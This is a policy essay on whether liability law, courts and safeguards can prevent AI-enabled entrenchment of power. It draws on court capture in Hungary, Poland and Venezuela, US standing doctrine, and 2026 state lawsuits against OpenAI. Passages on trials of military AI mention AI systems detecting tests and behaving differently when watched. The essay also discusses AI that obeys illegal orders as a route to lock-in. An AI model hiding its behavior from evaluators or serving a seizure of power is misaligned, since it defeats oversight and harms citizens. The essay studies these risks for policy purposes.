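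Weil wants strict liability for some AI harms. He expects a court applying negligence to ask whether a developer followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built the system at all. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a Rhode Island bill he helped design. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and it steals people's identities instead. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen this. Strict liability would give a wealthy developer a reason to look for new precautions. Shavell's analysis suggests that it would have a weaker effect on a start-up with few assets, which may have more reason to be careful under negligence.

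### Whether lawsuits should come first

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung give tort law, under which people sue for wrongful injuries, a "subsidiary" role. They think it can fill the gap until regulators act and reinforce regulation afterwards, but that a society that had to choose one should probably choose regulation.

One of their reasons is that a lawsuit can take years or even decades, and the parties usually settle before a court has clarified the law. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the similar criticism that almost none of these disputes produce a precedent to guide other courts. Weil answers that a legislature could announce the rules in advance. Companies would then change their behavior before the first judgment because they expected to be liable.

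Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry about irrational optimism. The threat of damages restrains only people who believe an accident could happen, so the developers who most underestimate the danger may push ahead fastest. Weil would make developers buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems. A developer that could neither persuade an insurer to cover a system nor raise enough money to cover itself would not be allowed to release it. Weil acknowledges that this rule is partly preventive. It would also give insurers something like a licensing power, though a developer refused by one insurer could try another.

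Weil has the better argument about who can judge the risk in one respect, because a jury in a near-miss case has already seen how the system failed, while a regulator has to estimate the danger before anything goes wrong. He also doubts that officials could write rules that would make advanced AI safe, short of a global ban on systems above some level of capability.

Weil goes too far in claiming that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. That is true of compensation, because a court only has to measure an injury that has already occurred. But his punitive damages require a jury to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never happened, and experts disagree about that risk. A developer that expects juries to dismiss the risk will not be deterred. Weil was still defending strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages in February 2026, according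 to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026).

### When the harm is intended

Most of this debate concerns developers who would rather avoid a disaster. Someone trying to seize power wants the outcome the law is supposed to prevent, and expects to control the courts afterwards.

Suppose a plotter has a 60 percent chance of success. A court could make him pay damages only in the other 40 percent of cases, when he would probably be going to prison anyway. If better AI raised his chance of success to 90 percent, the chance that he would have to pay would fall to 10 percent. The threat of damages is therefore weakest against the plotters most likely to succeed. Criminal penalties have the same weakness, since they too depend on the plot failing.

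Insurers are unlikely to help. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists chance among the standard criteria for an insurable loss, and a planned seizure of power does not happen by chance. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts.

Weil acknowledges that tort law can't deal with election interference, and that private lawsuits begin to fail if a government nationalizes AI. He points out that nationalization would weaken most regulation too. A government running its own AI program would also employ the regulators, who might find it very hard to tell the president that the program was unlawful.

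Near-miss damages could still give companies a reason not to make entrenchment easier. Imagine that a developer sells police forces an AI system that obeys any order, and an officer uses it to jail a journalist. The journalist could sue for wrongful imprisonment. On Weil's reasoning, a court might also make the developer pay damages for the risk that a president would use the same system against every opponent. That would encourage developers to build systems that refuse illegal orders. But the developer could argue that the officer was to blame, and US law often protects contractors who build equipment to a design the government approved. The court would also have to rule before a president used the system against the judges.

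Weil's proposal might therefore influence a careless supplier, but it would barely deter the plotter. Ordinary safety regulation could stop a private plotter whom the government was willing to restrain, but not one who runs the government. To limit either kind of plotter, a society needs structural safeguards that work before the plot succeeds, and a way to decide which safeguards are worth the danger they bring.

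### Waiting before an irreversible decision

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why an irreversible decision calls for extra caution. They wrote about developing natural areas, but their reasoning also applies to power.

Suppose a government is considering whether to put all its military AI under the command of one office, a step it could never reverse. In invented units, the plan is equally likely to bring a gain of 30 or a loss of 24. The average is a gain of 3, so the plan looks worthwhile. Now suppose the government could first run a limited trial that would use up 2 units and reveal which outcome to expect. Half the time it would go ahead and gain 30, and otherwise it would drop the plan and lose nothing. That averages 15, or 13 after subtracting the 2 units for the trial. Running the trial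 first is worth 10 more than committing immediately, because the government can still drop the plan. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

This advantage disappears if the decision is easy to reverse, since the government could then go ahead, learn from experience and back out. The advantage also depends on the government learning something from the trial. If the trial revealed nothing, the government would spend 2 and face the same gamble, for an average gain of only 1. If the trial gave the right answer three times in four, waiting would be worth 6.25, still better than committing at once. A trial of military AI might be less informative than it seems, since some AI systems can detect when they are being tested, and an ambitious commander would behave well until the trial was over.

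Precautions can be irreversible too, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). A society can't get back the money it spends on them, and lifting a ban on medical research won't bring back the patients who died in the meantime. A new inspection agency may also acquire a budget, a staff and political allies that make it very hard to abolish. Option value therefore favors whichever choice is easier to correct, which may be a safeguard or doing nothing. To keep an inspection agency correctable, a legislature might start with a small one whose powers expire unless renewed.

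### A test for safeguards against lock-in

A simple inequality brings together the worry about entrenchment and the worry about preventive power. A safeguard is worth having if

(p − p′)L > C + qL

Here p is the probability of lock-in over a chosen period without the safeguard, and p′ is the probability of the same kind of lock-in with it. L is the loss if lock-in happens. C is the ordinary burden of the safeguard, including the freedom and useful technology that people give up, and q is the probability that someone uses the safeguard itself to entrench their own power. The left side is the expected loss that the safeguard prevents, and the right side is its ordinary burden plus the expected loss that it creates.

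Suppose, using invented numbers, that L is 1,000, C is 5, and the safeguard cuts the risk of lock-in from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. It then prevents an expected loss of 15. If q is 0.5 percent, the right side is 10, and the safeguard is worth having. If q is 1.2 percent, the right side is 17, and society would be better off without it. The answer changes when q reaches 1 percent, so the decision would depend on a difference that nobody could reliably detect in a real institution.

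The table adds a third value of q and a much larger loss.

| Chance that someone uses the safeguard to entrench power (q) | Net benefit if L = 1,000 | Net benefit if L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +5 | +9,995 |
| 1.2% | −2 | +2,995 |
| 1.6% | −6 | −1,005 |

Dividing both sides of the test by L gives p − p′ > C/L + q. As L grows, C/L shrinks toward zero, so C matters less. For a very large loss, the test reduces to whether the safeguard removes more risk of lock-in than it adds.

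Those who want to prevent entrenchment can use this result against an objection based on cost alone, but not against the civil-liberties objection. A safeguard with a q of 1.2 percent fails the test when the loss is 1,000 but passes once the loss exceeds about 1,667. If q is 1.6 percent, the safeguard adds more risk than it removes, and a larger loss only makes it worse. The argument that lock-in would be so terrible that almost any precaution is justified leaves out the risk that the precaution itself adds.

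The formula also uses the same L on both sides, although one kind of lock-in might be much worse than the other. A ministry that abused its inspection powers might be easier to remove than a dictator with an army of AI systems. If the ministry's rule would be only half as bad, the safeguard with a q of 1.2 percent would cost 11 in total and pass. But a worldwide authority created to control AI might be harder to remove than any national dictator. L also depends on how often countries recover after a ruler captures their courts.

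An inspector with more power may be better at preventing a coup and also more useful to someone planning one, so a change that lowers p′ can raise q. A safeguard that seems safe in any one year may become dangerous if it stays in place, because a 0.1 percent chance of takeover each year adds up to almost 2 percent over twenty years. The chance of lock-in without the safeguard also accumulates, so a fair comparison has to cover the same period for both risks.

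A single total also doesn't show who is harmed. Surveillance might mostly harm one religious minority while protecting everyone. An advocate of redress could reasonably say that a low total doesn't justify violating those people's rights, and that they should be able to challenge the program in court whatever the total. A legislature can use the formula to choose among safeguards that respect people's rights, but it shouldn't use it to decide which rights people have.

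Writing a probability as p also does not make its value known. Tran argues that nobody can yet determine the probability or severity of AI risks. If p could be anywhere between 0.1 percent and 10 percent, supporters of the safeguard can choose a high value and opponents a low one. The test is most useful for identifying what two people disagree about. One may think a coup is unlikely, while the other thinks inspectors are easy to corrupt, and different evidence bears on each belief.

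### Evidence that would change the estimates

Estimates of p should rise if governments replace soldiers and officials with AI faster than they limit who can command it. Independent teams could also give military AI illegal orders and record how often it obeys, or secretly train a loyalty into a model and see whether auditors find it. Frequent refusals and reliable detection would justify lowering p, provided the AI couldn't tell it was being tested. Past coups are a weaker guide because the plotters always needed other people's help.

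The value of p′ depends on whether a safeguard holds when someone powerful wants to get around it. Compliance when no one is challenging the safeguard is very weak evidence of that. Better evidence would come from cases in which a president tried to dismiss an inspector or change a chain of command, but a rule prevented it.

Governments have long used emergency laws, surveillance and licensing, so there is much more history to draw on for q than for p. The useful facts are whether those powers expired on schedule, whether officials extended them to new purposes, and whether anyone outside the government could stop them. That history might make q easier to estimate than p, but it doesn't mean q is larger.

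Researchers would also have to decide which abuses to count. An inspector who leaks a company's secrets to its rival has abused a preventive power without helping anyone stay in office. Including such abuses would overstate q, but counting only proven attempts to hold on to power could understate it, because an official who succeeded might have been able to destroy the evidence.

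## Whether captured courts recover

When a ruler captures a country's courts, the damage depends partly on how long they stay captured. If an election can restore independent judges within a few years, victims may still be able to sue, though late. If it can't, the case for putting safeguards first is much stronger. Hungary and Poland have both voted out governments that captured their courts, and their successors are now trying to repair them. Venezuela's courts went more than twenty years without recovering.

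### How governments capture courts

In *Federalist* No. 78 (1788), an essay defending the proposed US Constitution, Alexander Hamilton wrote that the judiciary has "neither FORCE nor WILL, but merely judgment." Because courts depend on others to carry out their rulings, he concluded that judges needed protection, above all the right to stay in office during good behavior.

A government that openly defies a hostile court may alarm voters and lenders and give officials a reason to refuse orders, so acquiring a friendly court is usually safer. A governing party can start by letting its own legislators choose every nominee, adding seats, or refusing to seat judges its predecessors chose. Because sitting judges may have years left to serve, it may also lower the retirement age to empty many posts at once without accusing anyone of misconduct.

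The government can then take away the courts' jurisdiction over the issues it cares about most, such as taxes. A disciplinary body can suspend judges who still rule against the government, and a few suspensions may make other judges more cautious. Ignoring judgments often comes last, when a friendly court rarely rules against the government, although Poland's government did it within months.

Kim Lane Scheppele, a constitutional scholar at Princeton, calls this approach "autocratic legalism." Her 2018 article of that name describes elected leaders who use their mandate to dismantle checks on their power through properly enacted laws. Each law may resemble one in a respectable democracy. Many countries make judges retire at a fixed age, for example, and Germany's legislators choose its constitutional judges. A court that examines the laws one at a time may therefore find nothing wrong. An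 ordinary citizen would also struggle to show that four extra seats on a court had injured her.

### Hungary

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won Hungary's 2010 election with about 53 percent of the vote and two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution alone. *Fékek, ellensúlyok és hármas alá*, in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, reports that Fidesz enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and rewrote the nomination rules so that it could choose new judges by itself. Fidesz also barred the court from striking down most tax and budget laws, and ended a procedure that had let anyone challenge a law without having been harmed by it. The court rarely ruled against Fidesz's interests afterward.

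In 2012 Hungary's government cut the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that November that this was unlawful age discrimination. Hungary obeyed the judgment by changing the law and offering the judges reinstatement or compensation. But those who had led courts could not reclaim posts that other people had filled, so the government kept part of what it had gained.

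András Baka, the president of Hungary's Supreme Court, lost his post at the start of 2012 after criticizing the government's plans for the judiciary. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favor in June 2016 and awarded him €70,000 plus costs. By then his term would have been over for a year, so the judgment came too late to restore him to the post.

In April 2026 voters ended Fidesz's sixteen years in power and gave Péter Magyar's center-right party, Tisza, a two-thirds majority. Magyar demanded that the officials he considered loyal to Orbán, including the constitutional judges, resign by the end of May, but none did, according to Népszava.

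On July 13 parliament voted 139 to 6 for a constitutional amendment removing Hungary's president, Tamás Sulyok, with Fidesz boycotting, according to an AFP caption published with *Mađarski parlament potvrdio suca Ustavnog suda, Fidesz najavio nove pravne bitke* (Šaravanja, 2026). The amendment also made constitutional judges retire at 70. That ended the terms of four judges on September 1, including the court's president, Péter Polt, as Vallach reported in *Polt skončil na poste predsedu maďarského Ústavného súdu*. A fifth judge lost his seat under a separate rule about former members of parliament.

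Tisza used a retirement age to remove judges, much as Fidesz had in 2012. Tisza's defenders can point out that Hungary's constitutional judges had to retire at 70 until Fidesz abolished the limit in 2013. Fidesz challenged Tisza's constitutional amendment before the Constitutional Court, which said it lacked jurisdiction. Fidesz had contributed to this result in 2013 by restricting the court to reviewing such amendments for procedural faults.

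The new appointments drew similar complaints. Parliament rushed the appointment of Tisza's first judge in July, and critics compared the procedure to Orbán's methods, according to the Croatian broadcaster HRT's *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026). HírTV's *Toroczkai László* (2026) reports that in September a parliamentary committee rejected all five candidates from a far-right opposition party and backed only Tisza's. But local analysts considered the five judges parliament then elected independent, according to Infobae's *El Parlamento de Hungría elige 5 nuevos miembros independientes* (2026). One had been the legal director of Transparency International's Hungarian branch.

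Judges chosen by Fidesz will keep their majority on the court until 2028. The court has since struck down parts of a Tisza law on recovering state assets, partly because the law unjustifiably restricted minority investors' rights, according to Balaton Zeitung's *Magyar*. Magyar responded that oligarchs were lobbying everywhere and that he would end the matter within days. The holdover judges may have been obstructing reform or simply doing their job. The government's response when judges it chose rule against it will be better evidence of whether the court has recovered. Tisza has lifted Fidesz's restriction on reviewing tax and budget laws, which is encouraging because it gives the court more power over Tisza's own budgets.

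### Poland

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) won a parliamentary majority in October 2015, but not one large enough to change the constitution. The outgoing parliament had just elected five judges to the Constitutional Tribunal. President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, refused to swear them in, and the new majority elected five others. The tribunal ruled that three of the original five had been validly elected, but they never took their seats. In March 2016 the tribunal struck down a law that would have hampered its work, and the prime minister refused to publish the ruling, although the constitution required publication.

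PiS later gave parliament the power to choose the judges on the council that nominates new judges. Poland's president appoints judges from the council's nominees, and by 2023 the council had nominated more than 2,000 people. Repair is difficult because removing everyone appointed this way could cast doubt on many divorces, debt rulings and criminal convictions.

European courts intervened repeatedly in both countries.

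| What the government did | What a European court decided | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary cut judges' retirement age to 62 (2012) | EU court, November 2012: unlawful | Hungary changed the law, but some judges lost senior posts for good |
| Hungary ended Baka's term early (2012) | Human rights court, June 2016: violation | He received compensation but not his post |
| Hungary kept asylum rules that the EU court had ruled unlawful in 2020 | EU court, June 2024: €200 million, plus €1 million a day | Hungary refused to pay, and the EU deducted the money from its funding |
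| Poland cut Supreme Court judges' retirement age to 65 (2018) | EU court, October 2018: suspend the law immediately | The judges returned to work, and Poland repealed the change |
| Poland created a disciplinary chamber for judges (2018) | EU court, April 2020 and July 2021: suspend its work; October 2021: €1 million a day | Poland complied only partly, then replaced the chamber in July 2022 |
| Poland filled tribunal seats that already belonged to other judges (2015) | Human rights court, May 2021: a panel with such a judge was not a lawful court; EU court, December 2025: the tribunal was not independent | The tribunal rejected the 2021 ruling, and its membership was still in dispute in November 2026 |

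The most successful order was the one on Poland's Supreme Court. The EU court issued it within months, before deciding the case, so most of the judges still had posts to return to. The fines worked less well. Poland's daily fine fell by half in 2023, after further changes to the law, but it had already cost the country more than €500 million. A government that cares more about controlling its judges than about the money can keep paying, although losing the money may help turn voters against it.

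Voters removed PiS in October 2023, and Donald Tusk's coalition took office that December. It lacked the votes to override presidential vetoes, and Duda sent its bills on the tribunal to that same tribunal for review. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, describe the dilemma a new government faces in this position. Following every rule gives its predecessor's appointees time to block repairs, but breaking the rules to remove them weakens respect for law and may set a precedent for the next autocrat.

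In 2026 parliament elected eight judges to the fifteen-member tribunal. Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS had backed for the presidency, refused to swear in five of them, so they took their oaths in parliament without him. The tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, then kept them from working. The Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law, had said that a president may not use the oath to select judges a second time, according to Fakti.bg's *EC urges Nawrocki to accept eight new judges elected by Polish parliament*.

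On October 30 one of the new judges, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, suspended Święczkowski and his deputy and took over the tribunal, while police stood around the building. PiS called it a coup. By law, the judges' general assembly needs two-thirds of the tribunal present, or ten of fifteen, but only eight attended. They left out the two suspended officials and a judge whose appointment they do not recognize, which reduced the total to twelve and the quorum to eight, according to TASR's *Valné zhromaždenie sudcov v Poľsku súhlasilo so stíhaním predsedu*. The quorum was also in doubt in December 2016, when six judges backed PiS's choice to lead the tribunal, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Spór o kworum w TK ma swoją historię* (2026).

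On November 10 a chamber of the Supreme Court overturned the suspensions. Korwin-Piotrowska replied that only the tribunal's disciplinary court could review them, according to UA.News' *Święczkowski to again try to enter Poland’s Constitutional Tribunal*. A week later her group voted to let prosecutors pursue Święczkowski, who denied that a valid assembly had taken place. Fakti.bg's *The Dispute over Poland’s Constitutional Court Flares Up Again* reports that the government, which had been refusing to publish many of the tribunal's rulings, promised to publish the new leadership's changes to the tribunal's rules.

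Tusk's side has the stronger claim about who was elected, but its claim about the quorum is weaker. Neither side accepts the judges the other backs, so three years after the election Poland still has no constitutional court that both main parties would obey. Right-wing parties could win the parliamentary election due in 2027, and nothing suggests that they would keep Korwin-Piotrowska's group in place.

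### Venezuela

In 2004 Hugo Chávez's allies in Venezuela's legislature enlarged the Supreme Tribunal from 20 seats to 32 and filled the new seats with supporters. Four years later the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Venezuela to reinstate three dismissed judges. The tribunal declared the order unenforceable, and the country later withdrew from the treaty that gave the regional court its authority. In 2009 Judge María Lourdes Afiuni released a banker who had spent almost three years in jail awaiting trial. Police arrested her the same day, and Chávez demanded on television that she go to prison for 30 years.

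Elections came closest to reversing the capture in December 2015, when the opposition won two-thirds of the legislature. Before the new members took their seats, the outgoing legislature appointed 13 more justices to the tribunal. The tribunal then struck down almost everything the new legislature passed, and in 2017 it briefly claimed the legislature's powers.

In July 2024 officials declared that Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's successor, had won another term, but did not publish detailed results. The opposition published tally sheets from most voting machines, and these showed its candidate far ahead. The tribunal certified Maduro's victory anyway, and the army stood by him. After US forces seized Maduro in January 2026, the same tribunal, with his judges still in place, ordered his vice-president to take over.

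Hungary and Poland differ from Venezuela mainly in what happened when the government lost an election. Fidesz and PiS had tilted the competition in their favor, especially through control of public media, but officials counted the votes and both parties left office when they lost. In Venezuela, the captured court helped the government stay in power after it lost.

### How often countries recover

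Three countries are too few to tell how common recovery is. The Varieties of Democracy institute (V-Dem) scores countries from 0 to 1 for how democratic their elections are, taking into account freedom of speech and association. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) used these scores to find every substantial decline since 1900, meaning a total fall of at least 0.10. They counted a decline as reversed if a substantial improvement began within five years of its end.

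Countries reversed 98 (48 percent) of the 204 declines that had ended by 2022. Since the mid-1990s, they reversed 32 of 46, about 70 percent. In 93 percent of the reversals, the country roughly regained or exceeded its earlier score. The version of the paper published in 2025 gives slightly higher shares, 52 percent overall and 73 percent for the last 30 years.

These figures make recovery look better than they should. Forty declines were still under way in 2022, and nobody yet knows how they will end. A reversal also doesn't always produce a democracy. Bianchi and colleagues note that of the 68 countries' episodes that returned to roughly their starting score, 36 began and ended without democracy. They also found that nearly 90 percent of countries that returned to democracy after 1994 failed to keep their recovered level for five years. The only two that kept it, Malawi and Mali, were no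 longer democracies in the sixth year.

In another respect the figures are too pessimistic, because a country counted as "not reversed" may still have recovered later. Argentina's score fell from about 0.5 in 1966 to 0.1 and was back to 0.57 by 1974, which counts as a reversal. Its next military dictatorship fell in 1983, but that recovery doesn't count because it began six years after the decline ended. Chile's return to democracy in 1990, after Augusto Pinochet's rule, isn't counted either. The data therefore measure quick recovery and are of little use for estimating how many autocracies amount to lock-in.

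They also can't show how often people regained a working legal remedy. The index concerns elections, so a country's score can recover while its constitutional court is still in dispute. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented* names Poland among the countries that are becoming more democratic.

Recovery seems to depend heavily on how long the decline has lasted. A January 2025 policy brief from V-Dem reports that successful reversals began, on average, within about five years of the start of the decline. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that had broken down regained its earlier level after declining for more than ten years. Hungary is now an important test. A full recovery after sixteen years would suggest that the brief is too strong in calling such recoveries "close to impossible", but that warning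 will look about right if the new government keeps the powers it inherited.

### Court orders in the United States

V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, a status the country had held for over 50 years. No US government has replaced the judges on the Supreme Court the way Fidesz or PiS did, so evidence on whether officials obey court orders is more useful.

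In March 2025 the government sent Kilmar Abrego Garcia to a prison in El Salvador, although an immigration judge had forbidden his removal there. In April the Supreme Court said the government had to "facilitate" his release. Officials argued for weeks that they could do little, then brought him back in June to face criminal charges. In July the *Washington Post* reported that plaintiffs or judges had accused officials of defying or frustrating rulings in 57 of the 165 lawsuits the administration had lost at some stage. That is about one in three, a high rate for any government, although these are accusations and may not all be correct.

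In January 2026 Minnesota's chief federal judge, Patrick Schiltz, listed 96 orders that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had violated in 74 cases that month. Most involved people challenging their detention. Nobody has published a comparable national count of orders that officials obeyed, so these cases don't give an overall compliance rate.

The administration has obeyed some of the most important rulings against it. When the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the president could not impose tariffs under an emergency-powers law, the government stopped collecting them and imposed new ones under a different law. Importers and newspapers across the country follow a tariff ruling, while an order to release one detainee may go unnoticed. If officials mainly disobey orders that get little attention, they harm the individual victims whom redress is supposed to protect.

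Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks open disobedience is only part of the problem. In Gultasli's 2026 interview with him, *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, he argues that democracy in the United States is eroding "under the cover of law." He points out that the Supreme Court has weakened limits on gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favor one party. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court also gave the president power to dismiss almost any official in the executive branch. Huq says prosecutors who can lose their jobs this way have come under immense pressure to charge the president's opponents.

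He gives the most weight to a 2024 decision that made presidents largely immune from criminal prosecution for their official acts. He thinks it encouraged other federal officers to act as though the law no longer applied to them. He infers the link between that decision and particular officers' conduct, and supporters of *Slaughter* would say that officials who wield executive power ought to answer to an elected president. But his argument exposes a weakness in counting violated orders, because a government that obeys every judgment can still entrench itself if judges approve the laws that help it do so.

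Huq also points out that state and local officials run US elections, so a president who wanted to control the count would have to overcome thousands of them, an obstacle Orbán didn't face. That arrangement predates the current dispute, which makes it a good example of a structural safeguard, though a president with enough force could still threaten the officials.

### Ways out that AI might close

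Hungary and Poland used elections to remove the governments that had captured their courts. V-Dem's brief reports that the integrity of elections played a part in almost half of the reversals between 2000 and 2023. AI that replaced soldiers and officials could make losing an election less dangerous for a ruler, even though it would not abolish elections. Orbán and PiS left office when they lost, and they could not have counted on the police and army to keep them in power. Maduro could count on his and stayed in power with human soldiers, so a ruler does not need AI to remain in office after losing an election.

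Loyal AI would most directly close one route to recovery, refusal by the armed forces. In 1986 Ferdinand Marcos claimed victory in a fraudulent election in the Philippines. Part of the army rebelled, crowds protected the rebels, and other soldiers refused to attack them, whereas an army of obedient machines would have attacked. Splits within the elite would also help an opposition less if a defecting minister no longer took a department with him, though a ruler's allies could still control money or the companies that supply the AI.

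A leader's death has sometimes helped, as Francisco Franco's did in Spain in 1975, but not reliably. After Zambia's president Michael Sata died in 2014, his successor continued the decline until voters removed him in 2021. Financial and military pressure from abroad has also worked. The EU withheld billions of euros from Hungary, and many of the reversals in the 1940s followed the defeat of Nazi Germany. Such pressure could still work against a government that AI had strengthened at home, unless AI also protected that government from foreign powers.

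There is little evidence that captured courts can free themselves. In Hungary and Poland, progress against capture came mostly from voters and much less from victims' lawsuits. The record also doesn't show that capture is usually permanent. Most recent declines that have finished were followed by some recovery, and even a government with sixteen years to prepare lost an election and left. But all of those governments depended on people who could refuse to cooperate, so we can't assume the same recovery rate for a government that doesn't.

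Researchers could learn more by checking how many of Nord and colleagues' 98 reversals depended on soldiers, police or officials who refused an order, or on a ruler who left because he expected them to refuse. If few did, replacing those people with machines would matter less than writers on lock-in fear, but if many did, the recovery rate would be a poor guide to what would happen after they were replaced. The most direct evidence would come from a government that lost an election after putting AI in charge of much of its police or army, but if it refused to leave, that evidence would come too late to help the people who lived there.

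## Whether courts can act before the harm is done

Courts are most able to stop entrenchment while officials still obey them, which is usually before anyone can prove that it has begun. But courts can act only when someone sues, and US law makes it hard to sue over harm that has not happened yet. In 2026, nine states and four nonprofits asked courts to restrict the development of frontier AI before it caused a catastrophe. The same year, Anthropic went to court to stop the Pentagon from blacklisting it for limiting what the military could do with its AI model, Claude.

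### Suing over a future harm

To sue in a US federal court over a future injury, a plaintiff needs standing, which requires showing that the injury is coming. *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) made that very difficult. Lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups had challenged Section 702, the surveillance law that EFF wants Congress to reform. They often called and emailed people abroad whom the government was likely watching, and some had started flying overseas to talk in person.

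The Supreme Court threw out the case, five to four, because the injury was not "certainly impending." The majority reasoned that the plaintiffs would be harmed only if the government targeted their contacts, chose this law over its other powers, got a special court's approval, succeeded in intercepting messages, and caught ones the plaintiffs had sent or received. The airfares didn't count, since the plaintiffs had spent the money out of fear of surveillance that only people working for the government could have proved.

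In a footnote in *Clapper*, the Court conceded that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and later decisions treat that as an alternative test. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) then distinguished lawsuits over past risks from lawsuits over future ones. A credit-reporting company had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals, and had sent 1,853 of their files to other businesses. The Court let those 1,853 people sue for damages, but not the other 6,332, who had faced a risk of harm that never occurred. It added that a person at risk may still seek an injunction to prevent the harm if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial."

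Plaintiffs can sometimes sue over even a tiny risk if they can measure it. In 2006 a federal appeals court let the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenge a rule allowing continued use of an ozone-depleting pesticide. The rule raised each person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer by only about 1 in 200,000, but NRDC had nearly 500,000 members, so the court expected two to four of them to develop the disease because of the rule. Decades of research on sunlight and cancer supported that estimate, but no comparable research exists on the risk that AI helps someone seize power.

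Even with standing, a plaintiff who needs a judge to act in time has to ask for a preliminary injunction. The federal test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which the same group sought to limit the Navy's use of sonar, which can injure whales, in training off southern California. The plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. The lower courts had accepted a mere possibility of irreparable harm because NRDC had a strong case, but the Supreme Court called that standard too lenient. It also said that even if irreparable harm was likely, the Navy's need for realistic training would outweigh the harm to whales, relying heavily on senior officers' statements about that need.

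The requirement that harm be "likely" works badly for rare disasters. In the invented example used earlier, a safeguard that cut the risk of lock-in from 2 percent to 0.5 percent could be well worth having. A judge applying *Winter* would probably refuse the injunction, because the harm would have only a 2 percent chance of happening. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that judges could still accept a lower likelihood of harm when the plaintiff was very likely to win. That would seldom help in an AI case, because few courts have ruled on anything similar and the legal claim is usually uncertain too.

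A plaintiff who fears lock-in therefore does better to sue over a smaller injury that has already happened. An official fired for refusing to install an AI system loyal to the president has standing, and a judge can decide whether her dismissal was lawful without estimating the chance of a dictatorship.

If a president installed loyal AI in every agency, an official who sued and won might get it removed only from her own office. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), which arose from an executive order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States, the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which block a policy for everyone. An injunction may go no further than is needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The Court left other routes open, including class actions, and within two weeks a judge in New Hampshire had blocked the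 citizenship order for a nationwide class of children.

*CASA* would matter less to a lawsuit over AI training. The majority gave the example of a neighbor who plays loud music. A judge can't have the music turned down for the person who sued without turning it down for the whole street. Halting a dangerous training run would likewise protect everyone, however few people had sued.

### Secret surveillance in Europe

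The European Court of Human Rights lets some people challenge secret surveillance without showing that anyone has watched them. *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978) concerned a law that allowed officials to open mail and tap telephones without ever telling the target. Five German lawyers challenged the law, and the court heard their case even though the government said it had not put any of them under surveillance. The court reasoned that if people had to prove secret surveillance before they could challenge it, the secrecy would take away their right to complain.

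The judges warned that such a law risked "undermining or even destroying democracy on the ground of defending it," but they upheld the German law because a parliamentary board and an independent commission supervised its use.

In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the court explained when it would hear such a case. Zakharov, a magazine editor in St. Petersburg, complained that Russia made mobile phone companies install equipment that gave the security service direct access to calls. Russian judges had dismissed his claim because he couldn't prove that anyone had listened to his calls. The European judges asked whether the law could affect him and whether Russia offered an effective way to complain. The law could affect him because it covered every mobile phone user. Russia offered no effective way to complain, so he didn't have to show that he was at particular risk. If it had offered one,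 he would have had to show that his own situation made surveillance possible.

Zakharov won. Russian law required a judge's approval for interception, but the security service could use the equipment without showing that approval to the phone company, so nothing physically stopped it from listening without approval.

This is close to what writers on lock-in want from a court. The judges examined whether the safeguards would work, without waiting for a victim. But Zakharov had first sued in 2003, so even under this generous rule he waited twelve years for a judgment. Less than two weeks after he won, Russia adopted a law that let its own Constitutional Court declare such judgments unenforceable, and the surveillance system stayed in place.

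US federal judges could not simply adopt *Klass*, because the Supreme Court derives the standing requirement from the Constitution. But that requirement doesn't bind state courts, and state attorneys general can usually enforce their own states' laws without showing a personal injury.

### The lawsuits to halt frontier AI

Florida acted first, when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. His office had reviewed ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court. On September 28, Uthmeier filed a motion for a temporary injunction. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), he wants to stop the company from developing any AI model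 without independent safeguards and approval. He also wants to bar it from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, describing the product as safe, or prolonging conversations to keep people using it.

On October 14 the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate suits in their own state courts. They accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers and endangering children with a chatbot that flatters users and pretends to care about them. Most of their demands concern the product, but Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some would also restrict self-improving models.

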